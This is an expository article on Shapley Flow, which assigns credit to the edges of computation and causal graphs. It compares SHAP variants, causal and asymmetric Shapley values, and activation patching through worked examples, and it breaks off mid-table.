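# Shapley Flow and credit for the edges of a computation graph

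## Dividing a change in a model's output among its causes

When a machine-learning model's input changes from $x'$ to $x$, its output changes from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$, and several connected parts usually contribute to the change. For example, a model that predicts survival may rate two patients differently because they differ in age and blood pressure, but the difference in age also explains some of the difference in blood pressure. Attribution, or credit assignment, divides $f(x) - f(x')$ into shares, one for each part.

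One method, Shapley Flow (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021), calculates how much of the change in output passed along each connection between the variables by averaging over many orders in which the change could have spread. It takes part of its name from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain.

A simpler procedure would be to undo one change at a time and record how far the output falls. Wang and colleagues show how this fails with a model that outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs change from 0 to 1, the output does too. Setting only one input back to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both inputs get zero credit and the whole change remains unexplained.

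### Two runs of one graph

An attribution of this kind compares the run one wants to explain, which supplies the foreground values, with a reference run, which supplies the background values. In one example, Wang and colleagues explain a person's predicted survival, and serum magnesium has a foreground value of 1.19 and a background value of 1.37. They suggest that in medicine the background could hold values typical of a disease. If one uses many background inputs, the quantity to explain is $f(x)$ minus the average output over them.

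A computation graph shows how a model computes its output from its inputs. Each node computes a value, and directed edges carry that value to the nodes that use it. The graph has no cycles, so we can always compute the nodes in an order that puts each one after the nodes it depends on. A source is a node with no incoming edges. The sink is the node that holds the output being explained.

A causal graph has the same form, but its edges represent influences among real-world variables. Wang and colleagues adapt an example from Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a garden sprinkler, and the rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet. A model uses these variables to predict how likely the pavement is to be slippery. The season is a source in this graph, and the prediction is the sink.

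Such a graph cannot yet be run as a computation, because the season does not determine whether it rains. Adding a noise node solves this by giving the graph a source that holds whatever a variable's parents (the nodes with edges into it) do not determine. For a continuous variable, the noise node holds the prediction error: if age predicts a blood pressure of 120 and the patient's is 126, it holds 6. For a discrete variable, Wang and colleagues treat the noise as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the parents give a yes-or-no variable a 0.3 probability of being 0, noise below 0.3 produces a 0 and any other value produces a 1. An observed 0 could therefore come from any noise value below 0.3, so they draw several values from that range and average the resulting attributions. With the noise nodes in place, every other variable is an exact function of its incoming edges. A trained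 neural network usually needs no noise nodes, because its input and weights already determine every value inside it.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn more together than apart. A coalition is any set of players, and a function $v$ gives the worth $v(S)$ of each coalition $S$. The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition is the amount by which its worth rises when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. That amount generally depends on who is there already. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, deals with this by letting the players arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's value is the expected marginal contribution to those who came before. For a set $N$ of $n$ players:

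$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because those members can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways.

To apply the rule to a model, we have to define the players and the worth of a coalition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized using input features as players with its method SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the simplest definition of a coalition's worth. The worth of $S$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their foreground values and all others have their background values, minus $f(x')$. The empty coalition is then worth 0 and the full one $f(x) - f(x')$.

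For example, if both inputs of the model $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ change from 0 in the background to 1 in the foreground, the output rises from 0 to 9. If the first input changes first, it contributes 2 and the second contributes the remaining 7. If the second changes first, it contributes 3 and the first contributes 6. Averaging over the two orders gives 4 for the first input and 5 for the second. Each input is credited with the change it produces alone, plus half of the extra 4 that appears only when both have changed. For the model that outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, the same calculation gives each input one half, whereas undoing the changes one at a time gave each input zero.

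Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary way to settle the matter, but Shapley derived it from conditions that a fair division should meet. In the now common form, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) also uses, there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. For a model this means that they add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
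- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: for two games $u$ and $v$ and numbers $a$ and $b$, the shares in the game $au + bv$ are $a$ times the shares in $u$ plus $b$ times those in $v$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Each condition is needed to exclude other rules. When applied to the example above, some simpler rules each meet three of the conditions and violate the remaining one.

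| Rule | First input | Second input | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 5 | none |
| Contribution in one fixed order, first input first | 2 | 7 | symmetry |
| Contribution when joining last | 6 | 7 | efficiency (the shares add up to 13) |
| Equal split | 4.5 | 4.5 | dummy (an idle third input would get a share) |
| Split in proportion to what each achieves alone | 3.6 | 5.4 | linearity |

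Linearity is the condition least obviously related to fairness, but its practical use is clearer. It lets us explain a weighted sum of models by explaining each model separately, and handle many background inputs by computing the shares against each one and averaging the results.

How the Shapley value treats substitutes matters for any system with redundant parts. In one of Shapley's games, one player owns a left glove, two others each own a right glove, and a pair sells for one dollar. The left glove's owner gets about $0.67 and each of the others about $0.17. The owner of a right glove adds something only when joining after the left glove's owner and before the other right glove's owner, which happens in one of the six possible orders. A useful player can therefore get a small share because somebody else could have done the same job.

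The four conditions do not determine which game to use. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends a job applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is both male and a good lifter. For a man who lifts well, comparison with a background applicant who has neither property gives each property a credit of one half. If the background applicant is instead a man who lifts badly, lifting gets all the credit. In their invented population, 10 percent of applicants have neither property, 40 percent are men who lift badly, and the other 50 percent are men who lift well. Averaging over that population yields 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, although the model treats the two properties alike. Merrick and Taly conclude that such numbers explain a prediction in contrast to a chosen reference. That seems the right way to read them, since a share of credit has no definite meaning unless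 its background is given.

Exact calculation is feasible only for small games. Twenty players form more than a million coalitions, so practitioners usually sample random orders of the players and average each player's contributions. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders in their experiments.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, starts by turning each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the first state of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text to which every later part of the network adds its output. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes the stream, following earlier work on transformer circuits, as the main channel of communication between layers. With $Z_{l-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$,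 a common design has two steps per layer:

$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})), \qquad Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l))$$

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The attention step has several attention heads working in parallel, and only these heads move information between positions. Each head computes queries, keys and values from the stream. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones to get a set of weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those weights, transforms the average and adds the result to the stream. A change in the queries or keys therefore alters how much the head takes from each position, while a change in the values alters the information it takes.

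The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network that works on each position separately. Because heads and MLP blocks all add to the same stream, *Weight Patching* (2026) can treat attention heads and even single MLP neurons as separate additive updates. The final state of the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all heads and MLP blocks. A last matrix converts this state into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, where a higher logit means a more probable next token. An attribution explains a single number, which for a language model is often one token's logit or the difference between two tokens' logits.

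### Patching an activation

An activation is a value that the network computes during a run. Activation patching replaces it with the value from another run and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The first step is to run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. The second is to run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace a chosen activation, such as the output of one MLP block, with the saved one, and let the computation continue. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the block carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The block need not be involved in anything the prompts share, such as the English language or the request for a location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant,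 Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines the patched run as one in which every activation is computed from earlier ones as usual, except at the patched places.

Work on transformers calls the foreground run clean and the background run corrupted. Denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising patches a corrupted activation into the clean run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures the effect of denoising as the gap in performance between the corrupted run and the patched one. Denoising and noising can disagree completely, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third requires both, denoising only one does nothing, while noising either one destroys the behaviour. If one of the two is enough, denoising either restores the behaviour, while noising only one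 does nothing.

The Shapley value explains this disagreement, at least for components that work in parallel. Denoising a component measures its marginal contribution when it joins first, and noising measures its contribution when it joins last. If two components combined like the inputs in the numerical example, denoising would give 2 and 3, noising would give 6 and 7, and the Shapley values of 4 and 5 would be the averages. In both cases that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, A and B would get one half each. With more than two components, the Shapley value also includes marginal contributions to the coalitions in between, which neither kind of single patch tests.

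However, a component in one layer can act through a component in a later layer. Suppose head A affects the output only through a later MLP block B, B depends on nothing else that differs between the runs, and the output changes by 1. Denoising A restores the whole change because B recomputes its output from the restored value. Denoising B also restores the whole change, so the two effects add up to 2, twice the actual change.

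## Credit for edges instead of nodes

Giving both head A and block B full credit counts one change twice, because A acts only through B. Methods that give credit to nodes usually avoid this by requiring the shares of all nodes to add up to the change in output. If a change passes through several nodes, these methods must assign it to one node or split it among several. Wang and colleagues use the sprinkler graph to show what each choice leaves out. To keep the example small, they assume the model's only direct inputs are the sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement, so season and rain can affect the prediction only through those two.

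An example with invented numbers shows the differences. On the background day, in winter, the rain is 4 and the sprinkler is off (0). On the foreground day, in summer, the rain is 1 and the sprinkler is at 6. The season fully determines the rain and the sprinkler setting. Wetness is rain plus sprinkler, so it rises from 4 to 7. The predicted chance of a slippery pavement, in percent, is sprinkler plus wetness, so it rises from 4 to 13. If nearly all days in the data are like the background day, four common methods divide the 9-point increase as follows.

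| Method | Season | Rain | Sprinkler | Wetness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, causes first | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 4 | −1 | 5 | 1 |

All four methods average marginal contributions over orderings of the features. They differ in the value function $v$, which assigns a value to each coalition, or in the orderings they allow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution and urges researchers to state which one they use.

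### Filling in the missing features

Independent SHAP uses the worth of a coalition as defined earlier, averaged over background inputs $x'$ from the data. It fills in the features outside a coalition $S$, written $\bar S$, whatever the values inside it:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Changing the season while the sprinkler and the wetness keep their winter values doesn't change the output, so season gets 0. This zero correctly describes the model's formula, but it doesn't mean that the season has no effect on how slippery pavements are. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function.

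Filling in features independently also creates impossible inputs. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, in which a person who has never married can end up with the relationship status "husband". On-manifold SHAP, also called conditional SHAP, avoids this by averaging only over cases that match the coalition:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

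In the sprinkler example, the summer value of any one feature is enough to identify a summer day. Every non-empty coalition is therefore worth 9, and each feature gets a quarter of that value. Season and rain now get credit although the model doesn't use them.

This method relies on correlation, which does not distinguish causes from effects. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider a model $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$ that ignores its first input. Both features have mean 0, and the expected value of the second given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The coalition containing only the first feature is worth $\alpha\beta x_1$, and any coalition containing the second is worth $\beta x_2$. The first feature adds $\alpha\beta x_1$ when it joins first and nothing when it joins last, so its share is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$.

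That share is the same whichever feature causes the other. If the first feature is the season, the second is the temperature and the output is bike rentals, it makes sense to give the season some credit. But if the first feature is the temperature, the second is the season and the output is hotel occupation, it makes no sense to give the temperature credit, because warming the air would not change the season.

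Correlation between features can reverse the sign of a feature's credit. In one of Wang and colleagues' medical examples, the background age is 35 and the foreground age is 40. Independent SHAP gives age a credit of 0.1 towards the predicted risk of death, while on-manifold SHAP gives it −0.26, as if being older lowered the risk. The negative credit comes from the orders where serum magnesium is added before age. Given the person's magnesium level, the expected age is above 40, so adding the true age lowers the age used in the calculation, and the predicted risk falls with it.

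Researchers disagree about which of these two value functions to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent filling for almost all purposes, because conditioning confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend conditioning for risk management, because impossible inputs can produce implausibly large shares for highly correlated features. Both objections seem right, and neither value function uses information about what causes what.

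### Letting causes join first

Frye and colleagues add causal information by changing the orders. Asymmetric Shapley values replace the equal weighting of all orders with a chosen weight $w(\pi)$ for each order $\pi$, where the weights add up to 1:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\pi(i))\bigr]$$

Here $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The usual choice gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero to all others. Frye and colleagues use the on-manifold value function. In the sprinkler example, the season must come first, and knowing it fixes the values of all the other features, so it gets all 9 points. An effect would get a share only if its causes did not fully determine it.

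These values keep efficiency, linearity and the dummy condition but give up symmetry. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is too strict when one feature determines another, because the two then carry the same information and a user may want to credit only the cause. If effects join first instead, the values favour immediate causes, and wetness would get all 9 points.

The method needs only partial causal knowledge. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features. The share of credit for sex, which was fairly small under the symmetric on-manifold rule, became the largest because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

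Wang and colleagues object that the sprinkler and the wetness get no credit even though changing either would change the prediction. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, add that a cause can never gain credit from interacting with its effects, because it always joins before them.

Heskes and colleagues found that the shares can also change abruptly without good reason. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If all input combinations are equally likely, the average output is one half, and each input gets a share of one quarter when the output is 1. If we declare that the first input causally precedes the second, the first input's share becomes 0 and the second's becomes one half, even if the causal link between them has zero strength.

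Restricting the orders can make the values easier to compute. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that asymmetric values can sometimes be computed exactly in polynomial time in cases where computing ordinary SHAP values is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm.

### Intervening on the features

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, keep all orders but change the value function:

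$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Judea Pearl's $do$ operator represents an intervention that sets the features in $S$ to their foreground values regardless of their causes. Only downstream features respond. Setting the temperature therefore gives no information about the season, and the temperature gets zero credit in the hotel example.

In the sprinkler example, setting only the sprinkler to 6 on a winter day leaves the rain at 4 and raises the wetness to 10. The prediction becomes 16, so this coalition is worth 12. Setting only the season is worth 9, setting only the rain is worth −3, and setting only the wetness is worth 3. Averaging each variable's marginal contribution over all 24 orders gives the shares in the table.

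Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, had predicted rentals of 6,117 and 6,241. Both were about 13 degrees Celsius, which is cool for October and mild for December. Independent SHAP gave much the same explanation for both days, attributing the predictions mainly to temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature, and their explanations differed between the two days. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural, but they accept that giving priority to the root cause may be preferable when events have a clear order in time. The software package *shapr* (2025) can compute both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from a partial causal ordering.

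The weakness is that causes and effects have to share credit. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which $X$ causes $M$ and $M$ causes $Y$. The expected outcome is 0.5 without any intervention and 1 after setting $X$, $M$ or both. $X$ and $M$ each get 0.25, half the increase from setting either one alone. Wang and colleagues object that a feature can therefore lose importance just because someone included its effects in the graph.

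### From causal Shapley to do-Shapley

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, use the same formula, which they call do-Shapley, but they also apply it to real-world outcomes. For example, a streaming company may want to know how sales calls, discounts and bugs contribute to keeping customers. It has no model it can run for every combination of values, so $v(S)$ becomes the expected outcome $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley is the only measure that meets causal versions of efficiency, symmetry and the dummy condition and also makes the shares of any coalition add up to an approximation of the effect of intervening on that coalition.

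Without such a model, analysts must estimate the effects of interventions from ordinary observations. This works only if the effects are identifiable, meaning that the causal graph and the data together determine them uniquely. Hidden common causes can make the effects unidentifiable. The original approach also required a separate formula, with its own fitted models, for each of up to $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ variables.

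*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one causal model of the whole graph and simulates every identifiable intervention in it. In the paper's motivating example, about salaries, independent SHAP would change someone's education without changing their seniority, which education affects. On-manifold SHAP would treat a degree as if it could change the person's age.

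The number of coalitions remained a problem. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) group coalitions that are equivalent. In the sprinkler graph, for example, once we have set the sprinkler and the wetness, also setting the season or the rain changes nothing. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of groups, which ranges from $d$ to $2^d$ depending on the graph. In tests on 156 datasets, with causal graphs learned from the data, the number was often well below $2^d$. They leave open how sensitive the results are to mistakes in the graph. They also prove that it is enough to check identifiability for the $d$ interventions on single variables.

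### A chain of four copies

Wang and colleagues also tested a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$ in which each variable is an exact copy of the one before and the model reads only $X_4$. Independent SHAP credits only $X_4$, while asymmetric Shapley values credit only the root cause, $X_1$. On-manifold SHAP should, by its definition, give each variable a quarter of the credit, because any one copy determines the rest.

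Wang and colleagues did not include causal Shapley values in this test, but a short calculation shows that they also give each copy a quarter of the credit, because setting any copy also changes $X_4$. If we added a fifth copy, each share would fall to a fifth, even though the output would respond just as strongly to $X_1$.

Shapley Flow gives the whole change in output to each of the four edges along the chain, including the one from $X_4$ to the output. This does not conflict with efficiency, because the edges carry the same change one after another, and adding their credits would count it four times.

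### Switching off an edge

To give credit to edges, we need to define what it means to remove one. Wang and colleagues treat each edge as a channel that sends the current value of the node at its start to the node at its end. When we remove an edge, the receiving node keeps computing with the sender's background value. Other nodes that depend on the same sender still get its current value.

The sprinkler has two outgoing edges. If we switch off only the edge to wetness, the pavement's wetness falls from 7 to 1, as if the sprinkler were off, but the model still receives a sprinkler value of 6, so the prediction falls from 13 to 7. If we switch off only the direct edge to the prediction, the model receives 0 for the sprinkler and 7 for the wetness, and the prediction is again 7. Fixing the sprinkler node at 0 switches off both edges and lowers the prediction to 1. This shows the sprinkler's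 total effect of 12, but not that half of it passes through the wetness.

Repeating this for all six edges, with everything else at foreground values, gives these results:

| Edge switched off | Prediction | Fall from 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Season to rain | 16 | −3 |
| Season to sprinkler | 1 | 12 |
| Rain to wetness | 16 | −3 |
| Sprinkler to wetness | 7 | 6 |
| Sprinkler to prediction | 7 | 6 |
| Wetness to prediction | 10 | 3 |

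Every function in this example is linear, so an edge changes the output by the same amount no matter what has changed before it. These falls are therefore also the Shapley Flow credits. The negative numbers come from the drier summer, which partly offsets the sprinkler.

Removing one edge at a time fails when edges can substitute for each other. In the earlier OR model, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, switching off either edge alone doesn't change the output when both inputs are 1.

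Wang and colleagues again average credit over orders, here the orders in which the edges deliver their messages. The edge that comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each edge averages $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

A history is an ordered list of messages. In a deeper graph, a node may have to send its value again after one of its own inputs changes, so the same edge can appear in a history more than once. The set of edges that have carried a message then does not always determine the output, and the averaging rule has to specify which histories to include.

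### Recovering scores for nodes

We can still get a score for each node from the edge credits. Wang and colleagues define the score of node $i$ as the sum over its outgoing edges:

$$\psi(i) = \sum_{e \text{ leaving } i} \phi(e)$$

In a flat graph, where one source connects to every feature and no edges connect features to each other, each feature has a single edge to the model and the scores are the ordinary SHAP values. In the sprinkler graph, the scores are 9 for the season, −3 for the rain, 12 for the sprinkler and 3 for the wetness. The season's score equals its asymmetric Shapley value, and the two edges into the prediction have credits of 6 and 3, which match the independent SHAP values. Asymmetric Shapley values and independent SHAP match different edges because they use different boundaries between data and model.

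The four scores add up to 21 instead of 9 because a change that passes through several nodes is included in the score of each. Each score measures how much of the change in output passes through that node, so the scores are not shares of a total. Head A and block B would likewise each score 1, because the whole change passes through both. Those scores are correct, but adding them counts the same change twice.

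## The boundary of explanation

To get credits that add up to the actual increase of 9 in the sprinkler example, we need a set of edges that the change crosses exactly once. Wang and colleagues find such sets by dividing the graph in two, and they call each division a boundary of explanation.

A boundary $\mathcal{B} = (D, F)$ divides the nodes into a data side $D$, which contains all the sources, and a model side $F$, which contains the sink. The cut, $cut(\mathcal{B})$, is the set of edges between the two sides. These edges must all run from $D$ to $F$, a condition that Wang and colleagues state only in their proof. A node can therefore be on the data side only if all its causes are there too.

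Without this condition, a change could cross the boundary more than once. Suppose we put the season and the wetness on the data side, and the rain, the sprinkler and the prediction on the model side. Any change that reaches the prediction through the wetness would enter the model side, leave it and enter it again. The edges from $D$ to $F$ would have credits of −3, 12 and 3, which add up to 12 instead of 9.

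We can think of $F$ as an alternative definition of the model. If we collapse all its nodes into one, we get a function that takes the values on the cut edges as inputs and returns the prediction. The trained model is one such function. A larger one also includes the process by which rain and sprinklers wet the pavement.

### Five models in one graph

In the sprinkler graph, the season must be on the data side and the prediction on the model side. Wetness can be on the data side only if rain and the sprinkler are both on that side too, which leaves five possible boundaries.

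| Data side | Direct inputs of the model | Credits of the edges in the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Season | Season to rain −3, season to sprinkler 12 |
| Season, rain | Season, rain | Season to sprinkler 12, rain to wetness −3 |
| Season, sprinkler | Season, sprinkler | Season to rain −3, sprinkler to wetness 6, sprinkler to prediction 6 |
| Season, rain, sprinkler | Rain, sprinkler | Rain to wetness −3, sprinkler to wetness 6, sprinkler to prediction 6 |
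| Season, rain, sprinkler, wetness | Sprinkler, wetness | Sprinkler to prediction 6, wetness to prediction 3 |

The credits in every row add up to 9. The sprinkler gets 12 points in the fourth row and 6 in the fifth because the two rows are explanations of different functions. The model is sprinkler plus wetness when wetness is on the data side, and rain plus twice the sprinkler when wetness is on the model side, because the sprinkler then also acts by wetting the pavement.

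The number of boundaries can grow quickly. If one source feeds ten variables and each of them feeds only the prediction, any subset of the ten can be on the data side, which gives 1,024 boundaries. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate explanation for each boundary would overwhelm the user. The graph in this example has 20 edges, and their credits are enough to produce the explanation for any boundary.

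### True to the model or true to the data

Wang and colleagues use boundaries to reinterpret the dispute between independent and on-manifold SHAP. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes independent SHAP as true to the model and on-manifold SHAP as true to the data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent SHAP using the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The two features are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, so the average output is ½. When both are 1, independent SHAP gives ½ to the first feature and 0 to the second. On-manifold SHAP gives each ¼, although the model never uses the second.

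The justification for independent filling depends on the distinction between the real features of an object and the numbers we feed into the algorithm. Real features may influence one another, but changing one input number leaves the others as they were. Independent filling therefore gives the correct effect of intervening on the inputs, and we can calculate it without knowing anything about causes in the outside world.

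A Shapley value can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the dummy condition does not prevent this because it applies to the value function $v$, which in on-manifold SHAP depends on the data as well as on $f$. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but on-manifold SHAP still gave credit to the other seven. They worry that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses such a feature.

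Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, also appeal to fairness, but to support on-manifold SHAP. If the other features reveal a person's sex, a developer can rewrite a model to infer sex from them instead of using it as an input, and the predictions will have the same bias. To test this, they trained a neural network to predict income and then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the data. Independent filling gave sex zero credit in the second version, while on-manifold SHAP explained both versions similarly.

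These two fairness arguments are compatible. A credit of zero under independent filling correctly indicates that the formula doesn't use sex, and a non-zero credit under on-manifold SHAP indicates that sex is informative about the predictions. Someone looking for indirect discrimination needs the on-manifold credit, but it isn't evidence that the formula uses sex.

Frye and colleagues' other main objection is that independent filling runs the model on unrealistic inputs, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. They created data with 20 features, in which outliers were cases whose first five features broke the usual pattern, and trained outlier detectors that were all 100 percent accurate. A correct explanation would give the five largest credits to those five features. Independent filling failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise and in two thirds when it had the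 most. Combining values from different cases had itself created outliers. On-manifold SHAP made far fewer errors.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. Their first experiment used a model that predicted whether loan applicants would default. Replacing each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values lowered the predicted risk much more under the independent ranking. In the second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. The on-manifold ranking found more of the 40 genes.

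The loan result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model independent SHAP gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when we replace the feature with its average. The gene result depends on the type of model. When Chen and colleagues trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, independent SHAP did about as well as on-manifold SHAP had done with the sparse model. Training this model took seconds, while the main on-manifold computation took six hours.

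### Two sides, two boundaries

According to Wang and colleagues, each side is true to a model, but the models have different boundaries. Researchers who fill in features independently of one another draw the boundary directly in front of the trained model, as in the last row of the table. Asymmetric Shapley values use the boundary directly after the sources, as in the first row, where the season gets all 9 points. This credit is right for the larger model that includes the season's effects on rain, sprinkler and wetness, but it would be wrong for the trained formula, which doesn't use the season.

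On-manifold SHAP uses no causal graph, so Wang and colleagues construct a different graph for it. For each feature $X_i$ they add an imputed copy $\tilde X_i$, and the trained model takes only the copies as input. Every feature has an edge to every copy. A feature counts as missing until it changes to its foreground value, and the copies of missing features take values drawn from the distribution of those features given the known ones. The boundary runs between the features and the copies, so the model side contains both the imputation procedure and the trained model.

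In the sprinkler example, this graph has 16 edges from the four features to the four copies. Once any feature is known, all four copies switch to their summer values, so each feature again gets 2.25 points.

This construction reproduces on-manifold SHAP, but it changes the graph as well as the boundary. In Janzing and colleagues' account, each real feature determines only its own input to the algorithm. In the graph with imputed copies, the pavement's wetness also determines the copy of the season, although wetting a pavement does not change the season. No boundary in the original sprinkler graph would give each of the four features 2.25 points.

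In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) makes this the main objection to on-manifold SHAP. Rozenfeld shows that, for two correlated features, on-manifold SHAP averages the credits from two causal graphs, one where the first feature causes the second and one where the second causes the first. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the first graph gives credits of ½ and 0 and the second gives 0 and ½, so on-manifold SHAP gives each feature ¼. Rozenfeld knows of Shapley Flow and accepts conditional averages when a causal graph determines the direction, but rejects them when correlation is the only evidence.

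I would not say, then, that boundaries settle the whole dispute.

When researchers agree on a causal graph, they can read both independent SHAP and asymmetric Shapley values from the same edge credits, so they don't have to choose between the two. Without such a graph, calling on-manifold SHAP true to a model means only that it explains the trained model together with a procedure for guessing missing features. Researchers still have to decide whether that combination is worth explaining. Wang and colleagues call on-manifold explanations misleading in their medical examples.

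Assigning credit to edges does not prevent unrealistic inputs either. Suppose the sprinkler's new value reaches the wetness before it reaches the prediction directly, and the rain has not yet changed. The trained model then receives a wetness of 10 with the sprinkler still off, although the rain alone would produce only 4. Frye and colleagues' objection applies to this step as much as to independent SHAP.

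Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, because the two approaches agree when features are independent. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead uses both the model and the probability density $p$ of the data. Its credits add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$, so they reflect the change in density as well as the change in the prediction.

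Researchers still disagree about whether to use the on-manifold version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy", while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats that version as standard and leaves the alternative aside.

### The same credit at every boundary

An edge can belong to several cuts. The edge from season to sprinkler, for example, is in the first two rows of the table. Since each boundary defines its own game, the edge could in principle get a different credit in each. Wang and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call boundary consistency. For any two boundaries $\mathcal{B}_1$ and $\mathcal{B}_2$:

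$$\phi_{\mathcal{B}_1}(e) = \phi_{\mathcal{B}_2}(e) \quad \text{for every edge } e \in cut(\mathcal{B}_1) \cap cut(\mathcal{B}_2)$$

Describing the downstream model in more detail should not change upstream credit. If an analyst adds the hidden layers of a trained network to the graph, the network still computes the same function, so the credit for the season's effect on the sprinkler should stay the same.

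The sprinkler example meets this condition because all its functions are linear. But Wang and colleagues show with a four-edge graph that averaging over all possible histories can violate it. Edge $d$ leads to an intermediate node $A$, and edges $b$ and $c$ lead from $A$ to the output $Y$. Edge $a$ reaches $Y$ without passing through $A$. The cut contains $a$, $b$ and $c$ if $A$ is on the data side, and $a$ and $d$ if $A$ is on the model side.

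Edges $b$ and $c$ can pass on the new value of $A$ only after $d$ has delivered its message, so there are eight possible histories. In Wang and colleagues' game, the payoff is 1 when the messages so far are exactly $d, c, a$ or $d, b, a$, in that order, and 0 otherwise. Edge $a$ therefore gets credit in two histories.

| History | Credit for $a$ | Depth-first? |
|---|---|---|
| $a, d, b, c$ | 0 | yes |
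| $a, d, c, b$ | 0 | yes |
| $d, a, b, c$ | 0 | no |
| $d, a, c, b$ | 0 | no |
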